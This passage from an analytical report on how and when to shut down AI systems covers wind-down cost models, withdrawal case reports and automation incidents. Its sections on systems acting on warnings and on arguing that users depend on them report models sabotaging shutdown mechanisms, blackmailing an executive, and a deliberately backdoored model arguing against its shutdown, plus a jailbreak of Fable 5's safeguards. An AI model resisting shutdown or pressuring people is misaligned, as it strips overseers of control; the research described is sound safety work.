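Suppose that *C* is $200 million, *k* is 6 hours, and the system has a 0.1 percent chance each hour of causing a $5 billion loss. *H* is then $5 million an hour, and the best wind-down lasts 6 × ln(200/30), or about 11.4 hours. The danger during those hours costs about $57 million in expectation and the remaining disruption costs $30 million, for a total of about $87 million. Stopping at once would cost $200 million, but a wind-down longer than about 40 hours would cost even more, and a week's notice would cost $840 million.

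If the hourly chance is 2 percent instead, *H* is $100 million and *Hk* is $600 million, so the company should stop immediately. With these figures, stopping immediately is best once the hourly chance reaches about 0.67 percent.

A fallback that is ready to run lowers *C*, because dependents lose less at the moment the system stops. Practising the changeover to it lowers *k*, because dependents then make better use of each hour of notice.

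| Preparation | *C* | *k* | Best wind-down at 0.1% | Total cost at 0.1% | Total cost at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200M | 6 h | 11.4 h | $87M | $200M |
| Faster changeover | $200M | 2 h | 6.0 h | $40M | $200M |
| Substitute ready to run | $50M | 6 h | 3.1 h | $45M | $50M |
| Both | $50M | 2 h | 3.2 h | $26M | $50M |

The two kinds of preparation save similar amounts at the lower level of danger, but a faster changeover saves nothing at the higher level, because there is no time for any changeover. A hospital with an excellent two-hour plan for returning to paper is therefore prepared for moderate emergencies but not for the worst ones, which require a fallback that works from the first minute.

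Partial restrictions can also make a wind-down cheaper than an immediate stop. Suppose the hourly chance is 2 percent, but the company can cut it to 0.2 percent by removing the system's access to outside tools. The best wind-down then takes 7.2 hours and costs $132 million in total, compared with $200 million for an immediate stop. The restriction is worth imposing as long as it does less than $68 million of damage itself.

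### When the probabilities are unknown or the danger grows

Few people could say whether a newly discovered AI fault has a 0.1 percent or a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, a company that stops at once wastes $113 million. If it is 2 percent, a company that takes 11.4 hours has an expected loss of almost $1.2 billion, about $970 million more than necessary. A company that considers only these two possibilities should stop at once if it thinks the higher one is at least 30 percent likely.

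This result favours stopping only because of the figures chosen. If an immediate cut cost $2 billion, some wind-down would be best even at 2 percent. *C* may also be as hard to estimate as the danger, since a supplier often doesn't know what its customers' customers use the model for.

Uncertainty is also a reason to use mild measures early. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. A mild measure does little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives the company time to find out whether it is.

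The model also assumes that the danger stays constant, but an attacker may be gaining access to more machines every hour. If the expected loss grows exponentially at a rate *g* per hour, the best wind-down becomes

*w* = *k*·ln(*C*/(*Hk*)) / (1 + *gk*).

In the first example, if the danger doubles every six hours, the best wind-down shortens from 11.4 hours to 6.7, at a total cost of about $116 million. Keeping to the original timetable would cost about $148 million. If the danger doubles every hour, the best wind-down is 2.2 hours.

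### Losses that nobody can make good

Weighing costs in this way works tolerably well for losses that insurance could cover, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose the possible loss is $10 trillion, with *C* and *k* as before. The company should then stop at once if the hourly chance is above one in 300,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the decision would rest on a guess. If the loss is infinite, any suspicion justifies an immediate stop, which would rule out running almost anything.

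Another approach is to set a limit on risk first, then weigh costs only among the options that meet it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does this for pauses in AI development. A pause can lower total risk and still leave the risk in some month above the acceptable level. So the paper discards every pause that exceeds the ceiling or lasts longer than the developer's lead allows, and then picks the remaining pause with the lowest cumulative risk. In its example, a ceiling of 0.15 a month leaves only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8.

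A company could set a maximum hourly chance of catastrophe and stop the system if the risk rose above it, whatever the disruption. Someone would still have to choose that limit and estimate whether the system had exceeded it, but people could at least debate the limit before an emergency.

Stopping can cause irreversible losses too. If an ambulance service loses its dispatch system and a patient dies as a result, restoring the system later does not undo the death. A city might reasonably set one limit on the risk from the AI and another on the risk of deaths from losing it. Without a fallback, every possible shutdown speed may exceed at least one of those limits.

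A similar difficulty arises in designing AI systems that obey a stop command. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of utilities can't express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible, because the penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Their solution is to rank the stop command above every other objective. This works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the change to a safe state, so the people around the system still need to prepare for it to stop.

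### Systems that can act on the warning

A wind-down gives everyone notice, possibly including the AI system. In the first example, the wind-down saves $113 million compared with an immediate stop, but that saving disappears if announcing it creates a 2.3 percent chance of an additional $5 billion loss. Human attackers can also exploit the notice, for instance by copying what they want before the system shuts down.

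Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems react to an impending shutdown. Perez reports that in over 100,000 trials of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a study by Anthropic, leading models that faced decommissioning in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs. But Perez cautions that these situations were artificial, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time.

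Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for expecting a catastrophic failure to shut down advanced agents needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. He also thinks that some proposed technical solutions would greatly reduce the models' performance. If he is right, companies should be more reluctant to give up the benefits of advance notice of a shutdown for fear of how the system will react.

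A system may also cause trouble without resisting shutdown. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI whose top objective is to shut down quickly and whose second objective is some useful task. If its training has also taught it to complete every objective it receives, it may postpone the shutdown until it has finished the task, "possibly by making major changes in the world". *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes between obeying a shutdown request and actually stopping. The system may already have started other agents that won't obey the request, so its own obedience achieves little.

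These possibilities favour removing the system's ability to act before telling anyone that it will close. Perez explains that a model's output has an effect only through the program that runs it, so an operator can revoke that program's passwords and keys whatever the model produces. The company could then let the model answer questions for another ten hours without letting it send payments or change files. This would suit customers who use it for advice, but those who rely on it to act would still face an abrupt shutdown.

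An AI system can also fail by stopping too readily. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. An operator who makes a system easy to stop also has to verify the identity of anyone who asks it to stop.

### How dependence weakens the threat to stop

Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that few people depended on either model by then, and predict that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them and put them to more sensitive uses. Two cases with few dependents don't test that prediction, but the reasoning behind it is plausible.

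In the model above, dependence appears as a rising *C*. If *C* grows from $200 million to $2 billion while the other figures stay the same, the hourly chance that justifies an immediate stop rises from 0.67 percent to 6.7 percent. The company accepts more risk before stopping because earlier decisions to adopt the system created a real cost, not because it has become more reckless.

Other reasons for delay are harder to defend. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes people who can see that a system should go offline but are unwilling to act. An organisation may depend on the system for revenue, or for services that would fail without it. Powerful investors may resist any limit on their returns. Managers who have staked their reputations on an AI project may find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong.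 Outsiders will often struggle to tell these motives apart, because a manager protecting a career can cite the same disruption to services as one protecting patients.

A company's losses also differ from the public's. If its customers move to a rival that serves them equally well, the company loses revenue but the public loses little. If the system causes a disaster, the harm to the public may far exceed what the company has to pay. Both differences give the company a reason to stop the system too slowly. But a company that fears liability for a dangerous model may stop it too quickly, cutting everyone off within minutes and leaving customers to bear the disruption.

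A regulator that threatens to halt a system unless the developer fixes it faces the same problem. If halting the system would do more harm than tolerating the fault, the developer has less reason to believe the threat. A developer could even gain some protection from a shutdown by signing up hospitals and power companies as customers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the authority to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. That organisation is in a similar position, because everyone can see that it would rather not use its authority.

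Threats of smaller sanctions are more credible. The toolbox of O'Brien and colleagues includes caps on the total number of users a model can have and on how many applications can be built on it. A regulator that imposed such a cap would stop *C* from growing while the developer worked on the fault, without disrupting anyone who already relied on the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest ways to make stopping less costly for developers. Service contracts could suspend availability guarantees in an emergency, so that a developer doesn't restart a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation. Developers could also pool their losses in a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do. The club would need rules against free riding, and it would protect customers only if some of the payouts reached them.

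### When an AI system argues that users depend on it

An AI system may argue that people depend on it too much for it to be shut down. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, include this argument in a behaviour they call "shutdown avoidance". When a user is considering closing, replacing or scaling back an AI system, the model argues against it by citing the risks of transition, past investment or users' dependency. The system may be the model itself or another product.

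Researchers trained a small model to avoid shutdown only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard methods of provoking hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish it from a control model. The researchers then retrained part of each model, typically 3 to 10 percent of its parameters, on blatant examples of shutdown avoidance. The model with the hidden behaviour learned to avoid shutdown much more strongly than the control did. An auditor could therefore look for the behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way, because the researchers trained the behaviour into this one.

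One training example involves a healthcare software company with six months of money left, which plans to cancel an AI documentation tool costing $95,000 a year. In the good answer, the model helps write the announcement and says plainly that code reviews will take longer. In the bad answer, it urges the company to reconsider, arguing that without the tool engineers would spend 8 to 12 hours a week on documentation, at a cost of about $180,000 a year. That estimate values an engineer's time at $400 an hour. Ten hours a week would cost less than the tool at any rate below about $180 an hour.

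The scoring also shows how hard it is to tell self-serving advice from good advice. A judge model gives 0 to an answer that considers the decision on its merits and helps with the transition, and 100 to one that actively argues for keeping the system. Practical-sounding suggestions for delay, such as running the old and new systems in parallel, score 75, but a safety engineer might well recommend running both for a while. A fairer test would compare the model's advice on cancelling an AI system with its advice on cancelling an ordinary program that has the same costs and users.

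The argument may also be true, whatever produced it. If a hospital's AI system warns that nobody on the night shift can do its job, the hospital should check the rota. But the system's own estimate of the harm its absence would cause should not be the only one. In the first example, an estimate of *C* that is ten times too high lengthens the recommended wind-down by almost 14 hours. At the 2 percent hourly chance, an estimate more than three times too high changes the recommendation from an immediate stop to a gradual one. The hospital could get a better figure by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with staff standing by, and counting what goes wrong.

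## AI services withdrawn at short notice: case reports

Past withdrawals can be used to check estimates of the harm a shutdown would cause. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two new models a few hours after receiving a government order. In August, OpenAI gave the coding tool Cursor 76 days' notice that it would lose access to OpenAI's models, but then did not cut off access. Suppliers also regularly retire older models, usually on a published timetable.

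### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

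At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It required the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

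The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's statement, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to the model. He could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m., and he then ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57, but the next attempt failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. He had about an hour's warning, and only because he was reading the news on a Friday evening.

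Willison received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, another Claude model, but Anthropic's servers didn't forward his request to that model. A company's software would have failed in the same way unless someone had programmed it to switch models.

If the government was right about the danger, the delay also matters because foreign nationals may have kept access to a dangerous tool for most of an evening after an order that allowed no delay.

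The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says its own tests found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

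Anthropic stood to gain from that finding because it wanted to sell the model again. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The government's reasoning is much less well documented, so it is hard to judge whether the danger justified the disruption.

In its statement, Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It argues that this directive didn't meet that standard, and that applying the directive's test to every company would halt almost all new releases.

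Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, nearly 19 days after the cut-off. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* warned developers to find out what had changed before they reconnected their products. A customer could therefore face extra work both when moving off Fable 5 and when returning to it.

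### How a partial order became a total shutdown

American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't cut off foreign nationals alone. A supplier that can't block specific groups of users may have to cut off everyone to comply with any order that covers only some of them.

Checking customers' passports would not have been enough for Anthropic to obey the directive selectively because, as National Law Review points out, many people reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tool or an agent that calls it automatically. An American bank might pass every check while its foreign employees used Fable 5 through the bank's own software. Anthropic would also have needed its business customers to check their users, which nobody could have arranged on a Friday evening.

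Mythos 5 was an easier case because it had few users. The June 26 approval resembled the list of approved customers that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, but it came two weeks into the shutdown. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a list before the launch, some partners might have kept their access throughout.

A selective stop would have protected only some of the people who depended on the models. A British company would have lost Fable 5 under the order as written, even if its American competitors had kept it. Selective stopping could also make such orders more common, because a government would have less reason to hesitate if its own citizens lost nothing. And it would require people to prove their identity to use a chatbot, which many would resent and some couldn't do.

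Anthropic might instead have temporarily blocked all cybersecurity requests, which could have addressed the concern about finding software vulnerabilities while leaving Fable 5 available for other work. O'Brien and colleagues call this a capability restriction, and the classifier that eventually allowed the model's return is a narrower version of it. But the government had just learned that someone had bypassed Fable 5's existing safeguards, so it had some reason to doubt that another filter would work.

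Governments also have no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

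Anthropic says the last two indicate how quickly a bypass could become a real-world problem. They are therefore the most useful for deciding how much notice to give. There may be time for a wind-down if a bypass would help attackers greatly but takes an expert months to reproduce, but probably not if it's already on a public forum and works on the first try. The companies that drafted the proposal sell AI models or access to them, so a regulator would want to set its own thresholds.

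### What the suspension cost

Everyone who used the two models lost access, but the published accounts say little about who was harmed. National Law Review says that companies which had built Fable 5 into their products "may experience service interruption", but names none. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) covers complaints about Anthropic's reliability that month, but does not identify any customer that lost work or money.

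Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to sign up new clients. It suggests that the practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but that losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Fable 5 was unavailable for long enough to worry such a firm, but the firm could have moved the agent to Opus 4.8 the same night if the older model did the job well enough.

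The case is a weak test of the harm from abrupt shutdowns, mainly because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Any business using it on Friday had been using something else the previous week and could probably go back to that. Anthropic says the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably counts everyone who could have used it. Far fewer could have reorganised their work around it in three days.

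Fable 5 also came with a working fallback. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which said Opus 4.8 would answer questions on some sensitive topics in Fable 5's place. Users were therefore already getting some answers from Opus 4.8 before the shutdown.

Companies that had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically may have had more trouble. They may have come to rely on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to, and their software could have broken over the weekend, although changing the model's name would usually have fixed it.

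The other group was the Glasswing partners. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, so the partners had no equal substitute for at least two weeks. If one of them would have found a serious flaw in that time, attackers had longer to find it first. Any assessment of the withdrawal has to weigh this possible harm against the government's concern, because an attacker with access to the same model could do unusual damage.

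On June 23, midway through the suspension, Anthropic reported elevated errors across multiple Claude models. According to The Next Web, the errors affected Anthropic's chat service, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses. The Next Web doesn't report how long the errors lasted. A customer who had switched from Fable 5 to another Claude model could therefore have been disrupted twice in a month, while one who had switched to another supplier would have avoided the second disruption.

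Customers also had little prospect of recovering their losses from Anthropic. Mondaq quotes the company's standard terms, which let it suspend a service if providing it is illegal or would become materially more expensive. The terms exclude liability for any resulting losses, including lost data and profits. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but Mondaq expects this to be difficult for anyone buying a cheap or standard service.

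### Cursor and the cut-off that never came

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can choose between AI models from several suppliers. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the business on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would end its contract with Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken them before. Musk had admitted under oath, for example, that his AI company xAI had violated them.

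OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract allowed. But Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* notes that Cursor could have chosen an earlier date, so users couldn't count on the full 76 days.

Programmers who wanted to prepare had several options. The table follows Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

| Option | What the programmer keeps | What it costs |
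|---|---|---|
| Connect a personal OpenAI account key | OpenAI models for chat and agent requests in Cursor | A separate bill, and no OpenAI models for autocomplete, background agents or automations |
| Install OpenAI's own coding extension | Cursor as an editor, with OpenAI's coding agent inside it | Learning a different AI tool |
| Switch to another model in Cursor | The familiar way of working | OpenAI's models |

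International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that users could also reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. It quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic. The figure suggests that most users would hardly have noticed the cut-off, though Truell had a reason to reassure his customers, and some people may have used only OpenAI's models. Competitors also stood to gain, and an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

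On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the newer GPT-6 family, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use them. OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

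The 76 days' notice gave programmers time to switch and the two companies time to negotiate. If OpenAI had cut off access immediately, programmers would have lost its models in Cursor during the talks. OpenAI could wait because the danger it described was a customer breaking its terms of service. If it had caught SpaceX using its models in an attack, it would have needed to cut off access much sooner.

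Shutdown notices disrupt customers even when no shutdown follows. Anyone who moved a team to new tools in October did so because of a shutdown that didn't happen. If suppliers often announce withdrawals and then cancel them, customers may learn to ignore the warnings, much as operators start to bypass a safety system that trips too often.

OpenAI planned one immediate restriction, which was to stop supplying new models to Cursor. If it did so, programmers who relied on its contract with Cursor went about three months without new OpenAI models. Like a cap on new users, this slows the growth of dependence without taking away what people already use.

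### Scheduled retirements

On June 11, the day before the directive reached Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on December 11. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes six months as OpenAI's usual notice for generally available models. These models had been in use far longer than Fable 5, so withdrawing them abruptly would probably have done much more damage.

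Moving to a new model takes work even with six months' notice. Versions of the old models that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day as the models themselves, so those customers have to retrain or do without. Customers who follow OpenAI's recommendation for replacing GPT-5 mini will pay four times the old price for the text they send in and 2.5 times for the text they get back. Some settings that the old models accepted cause errors on the new ones.

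Advance notice helps only those who act on it. TecAdmin was still telling readers how to migrate about ten days before the deadline, and its *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) gives a command for finding the names of retiring models in a company's code. A firm that doesn't know where it uses a model can miss the deadline even with six months' notice.

Suppliers handle requests for a withdrawn model differently after the deadline. OpenAI's servers return an error, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5. Google planned to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from December 1. A redirect keeps the customer's software working, but its answers, speed and cost may change without anyone noticing. A help desk would probably prefer the redirect, but a clinic that had tested one particular model for summarising patient records might be safer with an error, because staff would know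 to check the replacement before using it.

TecAdmin also suggests running an open model on one's own server, since no supplier can retire it. A company would then have a fallback if a dispute with its supplier, or an export order against it, cut off the service. But the developer would also be unable to stop the model if it proved dangerous.

### How much case reports can establish

The Fable 5 suspension shows that an order against some users can cut off every user, and that a supplier can withdraw a model worldwide in under five hours. But a single case, even a well-documented one, is much weaker evidence of how often withdrawals cause serious harm or how large the harm is.

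The lack of reported losses could mean that losses were small, or that people kept quiet about them. A company whose product failed because it relied on a three-day-old model has little reason to say so. Lawsuits often reveal such losses, but contracts that exclude liability give customers little reason to sue. Anthropic had a reason to publicise its customers' problems, because it wanted the directive to look excessive, but it also sells reliability to businesses and might not want to draw attention to them. Law firms that write about the risk also sell advice on how to manage it.

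The sample probably also leans towards mild cases. When suppliers have a choice, they are likely to give long notice before withdrawing a model that many people depend on. The government's order came soon after Fable 5's release, before people could come to depend on it heavily. These cases therefore can't show what would happen if a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years were withdrawn without notice.

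Suppliers could provide better evidence from their own records. Anthropic could count the requests for Fable 5 that failed after the cut-off, and how many of the customers who sent them had switched to Opus 4.8 by Monday or stopped sending requests. That would give a rough estimate of how quickly customers adapt (*k* in the wind-down model). Fable 5's customers had an easy substitute, so the estimate would probably be too optimistic for a model that people had used for longer.

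## Vehicles, aircraft and data centres that stopped suddenly: incident reports

Few customers who lost Fable 5 had a reason to report how it affected them. There are better records for vehicles, aircraft and power grids, because police, accident investigators and grid operators write down what happened. The incidents below show how people and infrastructure cope when automation stops without warning, although none was a deliberate shutdown of a dangerous AI system. In one of them, the harm came from a machine that stopped and then moved again.

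### Robotaxis that block roads together

A robotaxi that stops because it cannot determine how to proceed usually causes only a short delay. If many stop at once, they can block the roads for other traffic, including the vehicles sent to move them.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes several driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A reliable count of the stalled cars is hard to find, and the press coverage describes blocked traffic rather than injuries.

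Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for a "confirmation check" before crossing. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo acknowledged that some cars waited longer for a response as a result. The company had an obvious interest in blaming the gridlock mainly on the outage and the dead traffic lights, as it did, though that explanation may be true.

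A calculation with invented figures shows how asking remote staff for help at dark traffic signals, a sensible rule for one car, can stop much of a fleet. Suppose each moving car meets ten dark signals an hour and asks for help at one in eight of them, and ten remote staff each answer 30 requests an hour. The staff can then answer 300 requests an hour, which is what 240 moving cars produce. In a fleet of 300, about 60 cars will be waiting at any moment, each for about 12 minutes. If the company doubles the fleet to 600 without hiring more staff, still only 240 cars will be moving, and the other 360 will each wait over an hour.

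Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so someone may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's software and remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, and Mission Local (2025) reports that the fleet was back on the road by Sunday afternoon. During the blackout, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later began updating its whole fleet with more information about regional power cuts.

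Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis would be much more dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire than they were during San Francisco's evening outage. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. A disaster could do the same, cutting cars off from their remote staff just when they were sending the most requests for help.

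A larger stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police started receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, blocking the roads. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 vehicles were affected.

The police said that nobody was injured and that passengers could leave the cars safely, but GDN Online reported that some passengers were reluctant to get out into heavy traffic. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and that one video appeared to show a resulting collision. These cars had not reached a safe state, and stopping in a middle lane probably doesn't qualify even as a minimal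 risk condition.

The length and cause of the stoppage are less clear. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that after about 30 minutes, an automated message in one car blamed a "network issue". Police called the stoppage a system failure and said they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that so many cars had more likely stopped at once because their communications broke down. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for investors, says that a cloud system failed, passengers were stranded for hours, and China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving on April 29. Those claims need confirmation from a more reliable source than an investment site.

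If the cause was a lost connection, the remedy is a car that can get to the roadside on its own, for example by following an emergency path already stored on board, as in the Safe Halt design that Stolte and colleagues describe. More staff or fewer questions could have shortened Waymo's queue in San Francisco, but neither would help a car that can't reach its operator.

The two incidents also suggest how an authority should stop a robotaxi fleet. It could tell the company to accept no new rides, park the cars and then collect them, much as Waymo did. Simply disconnecting the company's servers might lead to something closer to what happened in Wuhan. An orderly stop takes longer and depends on the cars' software still working, so it would be a poor choice if someone had hijacked the fleet and was driving the cars into people.

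### The Cruise collision: a planned manoeuvre that did the damage

Pulling over can be much more dangerous than stopping in traffic. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to reach the kerb.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. The following sequence comes from Exponent's findings as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*:

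1. A human driver, who then fled, hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car.
2. She fell out of view of the robotaxi's lidar, the laser sensor it used to detect objects.
3. The robotaxi's left wheel ran over her before the car came to a halt.
4. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, when it had been a frontal one.
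5. Because of this mistake, the car set out for the kerb instead of making an emergency stop where it was.
6. It moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath.

The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving would have achieved little even if nobody had been under the car.

The movement was also too brief for a remote operator to prevent. A car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds at a steady 7.7 miles per hour, and in perhaps twice that when accelerating from rest, so a person watching the video would barely have had time to understand what was happening.

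Whether a stopped car should pull over depends on how likely it is that someone is underneath. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, the car should pull over only when that chance is below about one in 10,000. The chance is probably lower than that for a car that stopped because of a confusing traffic signal, but far higher for one that has just hit something and lost sight of a pedestrian. After a collision, the car should therefore stay put until a person has looked, even though this would be the wrong response for a hundred working cars on a ring road.

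Exponent's conclusions call for some caution. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash, notes that Exponent's published report is redacted and appears alongside a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). But Cruise had good reason to resist the technical finding, which makes it easier to believe. Cruise had also admitted the central fault when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles on November 7. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

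The authorities were slow to stop the fleet, partly because they didn't know what had happened. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledges in a statement that the department cited the company's failure to disclose the dragging as one reason. For about three weeks before the suspension, other cars could have made the same mistake. Halting the fleet immediately would have seriously harmed few passengers, because the taxi service had plenty of competitors.

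More generally, an AI system may wind down using the same faulty judgment that made it necessary to stop the system. For example, a purchasing agent that has confused paid invoices with unpaid ones may pay hundreds of suppliers twice if its operator tells it to settle its open orders before it stops. Freezing the agent and having an accountant sort out the orders would be slower and annoy the suppliers, but it wouldn't make the error worse.

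### Air France 447: a sudden handover to unprepared pilots

Stopping a machine in place works only if it can stay still, which an airliner in flight cannot. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot and the system that controlled engine thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle).

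The aircraft could still fly. The pilots needed to hold a steady pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. Nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall in time to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

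The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded in its 2012 final report that the pilots had never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. They had received no high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying the aircraft by hand. The BEA recommended more such training.

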